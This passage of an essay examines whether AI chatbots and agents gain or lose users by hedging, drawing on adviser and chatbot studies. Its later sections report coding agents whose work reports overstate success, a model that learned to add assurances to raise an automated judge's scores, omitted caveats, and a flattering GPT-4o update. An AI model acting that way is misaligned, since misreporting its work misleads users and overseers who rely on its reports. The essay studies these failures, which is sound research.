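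Research on human advisers suggests that the two styles of hedge had different effects because people dislike doubt about an adviser's own knowledge but accept doubt about the outcome. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) describes experiments by Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons in which people predicted the results of sports games with an adviser's help. Participants thought less of advisers who introduced a prediction with "I am not sure", but they did not mind an adviser who gave the Chicago Cubs a 57% chance of winning. When they had to choose between advisers, most picked one whose advice included uncertainty.

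A chatbot that replaced "I'm not sure" with "It's not clear" might keep more users, but it would mislead some of them about questions that have a settled answer, such as the one about spironolactone.

Other studies of advisers have produced mixed results on how much people value confidence. In three experiments in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, college students tended to prefer an overconfident fictional financial adviser to one whose confidence was about right. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who think reflectively saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. This difference disappeared when the situation itself was highly certain, which again suggests that people are less receptive to doubt on questions with a known answer.

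Many people say they want to know when a chatbot is unsure. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly, and 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health or medical advice, compared with 59% for everyday questions and 42% for role-playing and games. But people can say this in a survey without having to use a chatbot that hedges, and Kim and colleagues' participants became less keen on a system that did tell them when it was unsure.

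### People dislike "I'm unable to answer", but do they reject the system?

The closest test of Xing's prediction concerns abstention. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 American adults 18 general questions, each followed by a reply from an AI system. Some replies were correct, some contained planted errors, and some said "I'm unable to answer that question". One group saw no refusals, two groups saw two (11%) and two saw four (22%). For one group in each pair, the system also gave a reason for refusing, such as having found conflicting information.

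Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with wrong answers, and least satisfied with refusals. They rated the wrong answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the correct ones on a five-point scale, so mistaking wrong answers for correct ones does not fully explain why they preferred them to refusals.

| Refusals among 18 replies | Satisfaction with refusals, no reason given | Satisfaction with refusals, reason given |
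|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason helped when refusals were rare. With four refusals, the improvement was small and not significant.

These are very low scores on a scale from 1 to 5, but they hardly affected what people thought of the system as a whole. At the end, participants rated it on 13 items, including competence, usefulness and whether they intended to use it in future. The average rating did not differ significantly between the five groups, but people with a strong dislike of uncertainty rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the systems that did.

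Every refusal looks like a failure if a company judges a model by users' ratings of single replies, but if it asks people about the whole product, two or four refusals in 18 may not visibly change their answers.

The experiment doesn't refute Xing. Even the higher refusal rate was below his 30%, everyone took part in a single session, and intention to use the system was only one of the 13 items. But the design also prevented abstention from being useful, because refusals replaced equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so half of the remaining answers were wrong in every group. Nahar and colleagues found that participants did not rate the remaining answers as any more accurate when the system sometimes refused, which was correct. A real model that abstained when it was unsure would be more reliable when it did answer.

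A hedged answer should damage users' goodwill toward a company less than a refusal would, because the user still gets an answer. The study did not include hedged answers, so this is a guess.

### Do users find out that a confident answer was wrong?

A company could also lose users by offering a confident model if they discover the model's mistakes. In their experiment with chatbot screenshots, Warren and colleagues told participants whether the reply was right and then asked them to rate their trust again. Trust fell by 0.57 points on a five-point scale among people who had seen a high-confidence signal and by 0.41 among those who had seen a low-confidence one, averaged over right and wrong replies.

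The larger fall in trust among people who saw high confidence may not be a commercial argument for admitting doubt. These people had initially rated the reply's accuracy 0.15 points higher. The extra fall in their trust was about the same size, so the confident chatbot may have ended up no less trusted than the doubtful one.

Whether the reply was right mattered far more than either signal. Once participants learned whether it was right, their trust rose by 0.45 points on average for right replies and fell by 1.42 for wrong ones. Their stated likelihood of using the chatbot was 3.58 after a right reply and 1.76 after a wrong one, with no significant difference between the types of signal. If users always found out whether replies were right, a company would gain much more from giving accurate replies than from adjusting their tone.

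Chatbot users seldom have anyone to tell them whether an answer is right. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested how much that matters when advice is presented as coming from a person. In their second study, 377 people, mostly students, estimated the weights of five strangers from photographs with help from a fictional adviser. The adviser was always right or always wrong, and expressed either about 95% or about 30% confidence. Some participants learned after each photograph how accurate the advice had been, some never did, and some could pay to find out. The table shows how credible participants found the adviser on a five-point scale.

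| What participants learned | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| That the adviser was right | 4.41 | 4.27 |
| That the adviser was wrong | 2.39 | 2.98 |
| Nothing | 3.54 | 3.20 |

When participants knew the results, they rated the confident but wrong adviser lowest and were more forgiving of one who was right but unsure. When they didn't know the results, they preferred the confident adviser. They also moved 93% of the way toward that adviser's advice on average, compared with 60% for the unconfident adviser.

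A rough calculation from these ratings shows what is at stake for a company. Suppose that the differences in the table also apply to single answers. If the user learns the truth, hedging a wrong answer gains 0.59 points and hedging a right one loses 0.14. If the user never learns it, a hedge loses 0.34 points either way. Hedging improves the company's reputation when

r × (0.59 × w − 0.14 × (1 − w)) > 0.34 × (1 − r)

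where w is the share of hedged answers that are wrong and r is the chance that the user learns the truth. If half of the hedged answers are wrong, users need to learn the truth about 60% of the time. If only a fifth are wrong, they need to learn it about 98% of the time. The numbers are only illustrative, since the ratings were for whole advisers and the loss of 0.14 was not statistically significant. But they suggest that a company benefits from hedging only if its hedges follow errors closely and its users often discover those errors.

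Users do notice some errors. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 81% said a chatbot had given them false or inaccurate information in the past 30 days, although 27% said this had happened only rarely. All of these people were still using AI, so the errors had not driven them away. But the survey excluded anyone who used AI less than once a month, and some of those people may have given up on chatbots because of errors.

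People are likely to notice mainly the errors they can judge. Someone who knows a town will spot it when a chatbot recommends a restaurant that closed years ago, but may never find out that it was wrong about a drug's approval. Users are therefore least likely to catch confident errors on questions they can't judge, which is where they most need a hedge.

Confidence can make errors harder to discover. Participants in Sah and colleagues' study could buy feedback for one lottery ticket per photograph. They bought it for an average of 1.58 of the five photographs when the adviser was unconfident, but only 0.63 when the adviser was confident. An overconfident chatbot could keep its reputation in the same way, because its tone gives people less reason to look for mistakes.

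### Does competition make advisers sound surer?

If sounding confident attracts customers, competing sellers have a reason to sound more confident than each other. Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, tested this in experiments where people tried to sell their advice. Sellers were overconfident even when the researchers paired each one with a single customer, and overconfidence helped them sell. They were even more overconfident when they had to compete. This also happened when some sellers were better advisers than others, so differences in quality did not remove the incentive.

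Companies that sell access to chatbots compete in a similar way, but the comparison has limits. The people in those experiments could choose how confident to sound each time they gave advice, whereas a company uses training and instructions to set how confident its model generally sounds across millions of conversations. Customers also use chatbots for writing, programming and conversation, so they may stay even if the hedges annoy them.

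A company also has a reputation that outlasts a single sale, and outsiders can test its products. Lay users can't tell how often a model is wrong about drugs, but published rankings partly make up for this missing feedback, because an organisation with thousands of questions and an answer key can measure how often the model is wrong. On the October 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' test, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, and it declined or only partly answered about 37% of the questions. The test is much harder than ordinary use, where the model presumably declines far less often. Still, a large company was willing to release a model that readily abstains when it doesn't know the answer, and was rewarded for it in the ranking.

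Such rankings reward abstention but not hedging. A company that wanted credit for careful wording would need a test that measured it.

### What companies have done, and why

The clearest public example of user approval shaping a chatbot involves flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and had used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training.

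OpenAI trained a model on what users liked in the moment and the model got worse, which confirms part of the commercial argument. But the company reversed the change when people complained. Flattery may be easier to notice than a missing hedge, however, because users could see that the model was praising poor ideas, while a lay user sees nothing odd about a wrong answer given without a hedge.

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) found that language models included a disclaimer, such as a reminder that the model is not a doctor, in about 26% of answers to medical questions in 2022 and about 1% in 2025. A company might drop disclaimers because users find them tiresome, but it might also do so because its models have improved or because people stop reading a warning that appears every time.

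A model can give fewer disclaimers without hedging less. Disclaimers depend on the topic rather than on how likely the answer is to be wrong, which is what a useful hedge reflects. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the correct reply about the blood pressure drug and the dangerously wrong one both ended by advising the user to consult a healthcare professional. That advice may have prompted some people to check, but they could not use it to tell which dose was wrong because it appeared in both replies.

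In a summary of its research on hallucination, OpenAI cited its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, which said that indicating uncertainty is better than confidently giving information that may be wrong. The models have not always followed that rule. When Tao and colleagues asked GPT-5 plain factual questions, its wording distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

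Training could make OpenAI's models hedge less than the company says they should, even if it wants them to hedge and nobody decided to remove hedges for commercial reasons. Reward models can turn raters' slight preference for unhedged text into a penalty for hedging.

Cost is another possible reason for not hedging, since checking a model's confidence by asking it the same question many times is expensive. This commercial reason has nothing to do with what users like.

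Some evidence suggests that companies choose not to make their models hedge, or at least give hedging low priority. In Tao and colleagues' tests, an instruction to hedge made Claude Sonnet 4's wording much more informative. A company can add such an instruction to every conversation at almost no cost. One that doesn't may worry about annoying users, may have found that the instruction makes the model worse at other tasks, or may not have made it a priority. The tests can't show which reason applies.

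Chatbots also differ too much in how often they use tentative language for competition to be pushing them all towards one confident style. Biswas and Lin found uncertain wording in 62% of Grok's answers, for example. Much of that may be a stray "may" or "possibly", but it suggests that a commercial chatbot can use tentative language often and still find users.

A company could settle the question by comparing how many users return a month after getting hedged or unhedged answers. Without such a comparison, the evidence shows only that companies train on user approval and that their models hedge too little. The claim that companies suppress hedges to keep users is an inference from those two facts.

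### Who pays for a confident mistake?

Errors can also cost a company money directly. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) mentions a company whose share price dropped after its AI product made a factual error in a public demonstration. *New sources of inaccuracy* cites Air Canada, whose chatbot misled a passenger about the airline's discount for bereaved travellers. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him.

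The airline differed from the developer of a general chatbot because it was giving information about its own fares. Legal risk also doesn't necessarily encourage hedging that helps users. To protect itself, a company can put the same disclaimer under every answer, which is cheaper than working out which answers are doubtful. Hedging every answer would also protect the company, but users would soon learn to ignore the hedges.

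Professional buyers may have a stronger influence. A hospital choosing a model for its staff can first test it on hundreds of questions with known answers, and it bears much of the cost if staff act on a wrong answer. Its position is like that of the participants in Sah and colleagues' study who got free feedback. Those participants gave their lowest ratings to advisers who were confident and wrong. Hospital staff can also pass a doubtful question to a colleague, so a hedge or a refusal is more useful to them than to someone alone at home.

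Professional products could end up hedging carefully while free chatbots sound sure of everything. Lay users would then be the least likely to get warnings, even though they need them most. But developers often offer the same model to both groups, so improvements they make for hospitals may also reach the public.

### Leaving out the doubtful parts

A company worried that hedges would put people off could instead remove doubtful content from an answer. Do and Geyer tested this with 148 employees of IBM, where they both worked. Each participant read four short biographies that ChatGPT had written about obscure people. On average, 43% of the factual claims in the biographies were wrong. Participants then judged whether a statement about each person was correct, using the biography and, if they wished, a link to Wikipedia.

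Five groups saw the biographies in different forms. For one group, the researchers replaced wrong claims with vaguer, true ones, so that "moving to Paris in 1950" might become "moving to another country in the 1950s". For another, they cut the wrong claims and marked each gap with dots.

| Form of the biography | Trust in the system (1–5) | Desire to use it (1–5) | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
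| Unchanged | 3.22 | 2.26 | 78% |
| Wrong claims highlighted | 3.23 | 2.46 | 66% |
| Right claims highlighted | 3.31 | 2.48 | 78% |
| Wrong claims removed | 3.87 | 2.83 | 86% |
| Wrong claims made vague | 3.87 | 2.90 | 90% |

Removing the errors or making them vague led to significantly higher trust than in the other three groups. These two groups also judged significantly more statements correctly than the group that saw the errors highlighted, but not significantly more than the group that saw the unchanged text. They did not rate the answers as significantly less complete, even when dots marked the missing content. Desire to use the system did not differ significantly between groups, so the study doesn't show that withholding content would win or keep users.

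The result suggests that a company could earn more trust without admitting doubt, but the comparison greatly favours withholding. People had already labelled every claim as right or wrong, and the researchers corrected the vague versions by hand. A real system would have to rely on the model's own confidence, so it would also remove some true claims and leave some false ones. In Yona and colleagues' simulation, a model had to withhold about half of its right answers to reduce its errors from 25% to 5%.

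How well withholding works also depends on the question. Someone who asks how doctors treat acne would lose little if the reply left out the claim about spironolactone's FDA approval and kept the true statement that doctors sometimes prescribe the drug. But someone who asks whether the FDA has approved it would get no answer. For a question about a dose, a vaguer answer could be useless or even dangerous.

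Readers of a vague answer may also not realise that the model was unsure. A hedge at least shows them which claim to check, and the dots in Do and Geyer's biographies showed where something was missing. If a company hides such gaps, a lay user cannot tell a cautious answer from a complete one.

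## Do hedges help when the work is long or beyond the user's knowledge?

Most of the experiments so far used short questions, each with one answer that someone could look up. But people also ask language models for long reports and hand whole tasks to agents, systems that let a model search the web, edit files or run programs for minutes or hours with little supervision. A long report or a finished program contains many claims, some of which depend on others, and checking them all may take as long as doing the work.

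### Twenty claims and one warning

Suppose a report makes 20 independent claims, each 95% likely to be right. The chance that all of them are right is

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

so nearly two reports in three contain at least one error. A hedge at the top ("Some of this may be wrong") would be justified, but it doesn't tell the reader where to look. A reader who has time to check five claims, and picks them at random, has a one in four chance of catching any particular error.

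Hedging individual claims helps only if the model is more confident in some than in others. If it is 95% confident in each of 20 claims, wording that accurately reflects its confidence will make them all sound equally certain. Suppose instead that it is 99% confident in 15 claims and 84% confident in the other five. The chance that the whole report is right is still about 36%, but the five less certain claims now account for about 84% of the expected errors. If the model hedges those five and its confidence is accurate, a reader with time to check five claims knows which ones to check.

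The calculation changes when errors depend on one another. If all 20 claims rest on the same reading of one source, they may all be right 95% of the time and all be wrong the other 5%. A single hedge on that reading is then more useful than a separate hedge on each claim. In a program, one wrong step can make the result wrong even if the other steps are correct.

Older models rarely hedged the right details in long answers. In *UNCLE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked ten models for passages covering specified details, such as the director, cast and running time of *The Godfather*, and told them to hedge anything they were unsure of. The researchers also asked each model about every detail separately, five times, and counted a detail as unknown to the model if all five answers were wrong. In their long answers, the models hedged only 0.8% to 6% of the details they didn't know. Many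 of their hedges were also misplaced. Only 8% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's hedges fell on details it didn't know, and the highest figure, for a small Qwen model, was 58%. Newer models may do better, since telling a later Claude model to hedge made its wording much more informative on short questions.

### Marking the doubtful parts

An interface can mark the doubtful parts of an answer instead of relying on the model to hedge. In an experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, neither of two such displays improved accuracy. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often, and a diagram that scored each step of the argument made them check outside sources less.

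The drop in checking looks less worrying because it may have come mainly on questions the AI answered correctly. People who saw the diagram ran a web search on about 16% of questions when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong, while the group with no display searched on 34% of questions overall. The diagram also made people less sure of their own final answers, with an average rating of 3.96 out of 5 compared with 4.25. A single score for the whole reply lowered confidence less (4.09), and word shading had no significant effect.

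Some participants said the shading showed them what to check, while others found it distracting. Its main weakness may be that most of a fluent but wrong answer can be unshaded, which may reassure readers. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites a study in which highlighting words by their probability did not change programmers' behaviour, but notes that cues flagging likely errors can direct their attention.

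In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a tool for long answers that highlights doubtful words, sentences, passages and connections between statements, and ranks them by how much they need checking. Each highlight comes with an explanation of what might be wrong and a suggested next step, such as searching the web or asking a follow-up question. Most of the ranking relies on a scoring program trained on 7,059 labelled pieces of text to predict factual errors from signals recorded while a model writes.

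The researchers tested U-Lens with 18 regular users of language models, aged 18 to 26. Each person reviewed two long answers on similar topics, one with U-Lens and one with a simpler display that labelled each sentence's support as low, medium or high. They imagined they were preparing background material for a teammate and could check only five items in each answer.

| Outcome | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
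|---|---|---|
| Total time | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks spent on text with no error, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Checked items judged correctly | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0–5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in correct judgments. With U-Lens, about 97% of the items people checked were real errors, but people still misjudged more than a quarter of the items they checked. If they had marked every one of those items wrong without looking, they would have been right about 97% of the time. Some of the misjudgments may have been items that people recorded as impossible to verify. Even so, a precise warning did not ensure that people recognised the error.

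The highlights also drew attention away from the rest of the text. One participant said of an error in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". The study measured how well people used their five checks, but not how many errors remained in the finished documents.

### What agents leave out of their reports

An agent's final report may describe hours of work that the user never saw. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) found that the steps most likely to cause failure occur throughout an agent's run, not just near the final answer. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes how, once an agent acts on an uncertain conclusion, that conclusion enters its record of the task and later steps treat it as established. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the results agents pass from one step to the next look clean because they leave out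 the uncertainty behind them. The final report may therefore present the user with a guess that looks like a fact.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), participants used a web-browsing agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer, although participants could step in at any time. The researchers noticed that the agent consistently assumed the user lived outside Washington State, because claiming residency on the aquarium's website meant ticking a box. "I assumed you don't live in Washington" would help a user more than "This figure may be wrong", because the user can check it at once.

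Agents often report more success than they have achieved. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents. Of these reports, 37% contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support, and 13% contained three or more. In a separate set of 339 such claims, which agents had admitted to after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved.

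In one case, an agent rebuilt a plug-in, tested it on a mock-up and reported that it "should start normally". The user tried the plug-in at once, and it hung. The word "should" hedged the claim somewhat, but it would have been much more useful for the agent to say that it had not tested the plug-in with the real program.

Challenging a report took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and about 13 minutes of recorded work by the agent, although half the cases took less than six minutes. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 18% in other conversations. These figures cover only the problems that users caught, and the records can't show how many false assurances they accepted or how much a less experienced user would have missed.

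Agents also rarely hedge while they work. In the puzzle game used by Poelitz and colleagues, three OpenAI models hedged in fewer than 1% of their turns. They asked for clarification more often, from 3.5% of turns for GPT-4.1 to 16.7% for GPT-5. GPT-5 asked on 22% of turns where the original player had chosen the wrong piece, compared with 11% of other turns, so at least some of its questions came at useful moments.

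### Would an honest report contain the right doubts?

An agent can report its confidence faithfully and still mislead the user if that confidence is too high. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models attempted 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent running on the same model then inspected the finished work and estimated the chance it was correct.

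| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate of success | Discrimination (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

The estimates were far too high and were little better than chance at distinguishing good work from bad. The reviewing agent gave 72% of the failed programs at least a 70% chance of success. If it had accurately put those numbers into words, it would have told the user that most of the failed programs probably worked.

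Doubts during the work were no more informative. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, but it fell somewhat more on tasks that succeeded than on those that failed. *Last Step Matters* (2026) also found that early uncertainty does not predict failure for agents that research a question over many steps. Confidence stated after the agent's last change of direction was much more predictive. If that holds more widely, an agent should express the doubts it has when it finishes, rather than repeat the ones it had along the way. But the reviews of finished programs show that waiting until the end is not always enough. These results may not conflict, because the two studies used different tasks and a separate agent made the estimates in the programming study.

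### Do people act on what an agent discloses?

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested an interface that listed the task's requirements, whether the agent had met each one, and what the agent had assumed. Twelve employees of a large technology company each judged eight finished tasks, half with this interface and half with the usual log of the agent's actions. Half of the results were wrong.

When participants spotted an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the log. Their overall accuracy was similar, at 77% with the interface and 73% with the log. The reported averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong results with each display, so the small difference in accuracy came from how they judged the right results. They were also more confident about the wrong results they accepted with the new interface, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared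 with 3.6 with the log.

The list was based on the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement could get a green tick even when the agent had not met it. The ticks may have influenced participants more than the assumptions listed below them. The study had only twelve participants, so it is weak evidence about the size of any effect, but it gives reason for caution about placing expressions of doubt next to a long list of reassurances.

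People may also check less as they get used to agents. *Waypoint* (2026) cites research in which reviewers approved more and commented less as they saw more code written by agents, though this could partly be because the code was better.

None of these studies gave lay users the same agent's report with and without hedges. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) still lists as an open question how to show an agent's uncertainty so that non-experts can understand and act on it.

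### When the user can't check

A hedge can prompt lay users to check an answer, but they may still lack the knowledge to do so. One participant in the study by Villavicencio and colleagues reported carefully verifying the answers by web search and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right. The researchers conclude that prompting people to think critically is not enough for complex questions, and that users also need help understanding what they find.

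Professionals face the same problem when they work outside their own field. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) quotes a developer who had used an agent to write software in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," he said, though he admitted that he wasn't qualified to judge Go code. If the agent had hedged on a particular line, he would have known to worry about it but not whether it was wrong.

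Another developer in that study gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when they agreed. This takes little effort and no expertise, but models can share the same mistakes. Kaddour and colleagues asked their three models to predict, before any work began, whether agents would solve each task. All three made the same prediction for 87% of the tasks, but they were right in only 13% of those cases. Agreement between models is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between people who have checked independently.

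A user who can't check an answer can still ask someone who can. By the usual cost-benefit rule, a reliable $50 consultation is worthwhile if a hedged answer has a one in five chance of being wrong and acting on an error would cost more than $250. A pharmacist can often settle a question about a drug for free. A hedge on a specific claim makes consulting an expert cheaper, because the user can bring one question instead of a ten-page report.

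The user can also wait, or do without the answer. Someone might put off changing a medicine until their next appointment, or leave a doubtful paragraph out of an essay. Before designing U-Lens, Mei and colleagues watched 12 people read long answers. These readers searched for a doubtful name or date, but if a whole passage seemed doubtful, they asked for a new version, tried another model or abandoned the passage. When a point mattered little, some just kept in mind that it was uncertain.

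Waiting for an answer and going without one both have drawbacks, which are worse for people who have no pharmacist or lawyer to ask. An accurate "I'm not sure" may leave them to choose between acting on a doubtful answer and having none. The hedge still helps them avoid treating the answer as settled, and it may help them choose a step they can reverse.

### When the model doesn't notice, or doesn't say

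A model's hedges also can't warn users about errors the model has not detected. When Poelitz and colleagues replaced distinct pieces in their puzzle with ones that looked like the target, errors rose from 19% to 50%, but the models' reported uncertainty barely changed. The models often assigned one wrong piece almost as much confidence as they had given the right one, rather than dividing their confidence among the similar pieces. Vague instructions, by contrast, raised both errors and reported uncertainty. So users might see a hedge when their request is unclear but not when the model has confused two similar drugs.

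A model can also be uncertain without its reply showing it. According to Yona and colleagues, the best current models typically score only 0.5 to 0.7 for how well their hedges match their uncertainty, and a model that never hedged would score about 0.5. Similarly, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.1 left caveats out of its replies.

Training can produce these omissions without any intention to deceive, because it can reward reassurance if whoever scores the work relies on what the model reports. Yang, He and colleagues cite a model that was trained to predict the results of an agent's actions and learned to add assurances of success. These assurances raised its scores from an automated judge without making the predictions more accurate. An agent trained in a similar way could learn to leave out doubts that would lower its reward.

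A lay user can't tell from an unhedged statement alone whether the confidence is justified, the model has missed an error, or it has left out a doubt. Better hedging can make models omit fewer doubts, but the user needs evidence from another source to catch errors the models miss.

Some of that evidence can come from the records of the agent's work. Yang, He and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with what the agent did. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers gave the same model the same records and only asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it found 60%. If the company behind the agent ran this check automatically, lay users could benefit from it without understanding the code. But the check only compares the report with the records, so it would not catch the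 error if an agent relied on a mistaken source and accurately reported doing so.

Users can also ask a model to look for faults instead of asking whether the work is right. In the programming experiment, the reviewing agent rated 72% of failures at least 70% likely to succeed, but this fell to 45% when it was told to find bugs. The instructions lowered GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates of success about equally for good and bad work. The other two models' estimates fell more for bad work, but those differences could be due to chance.
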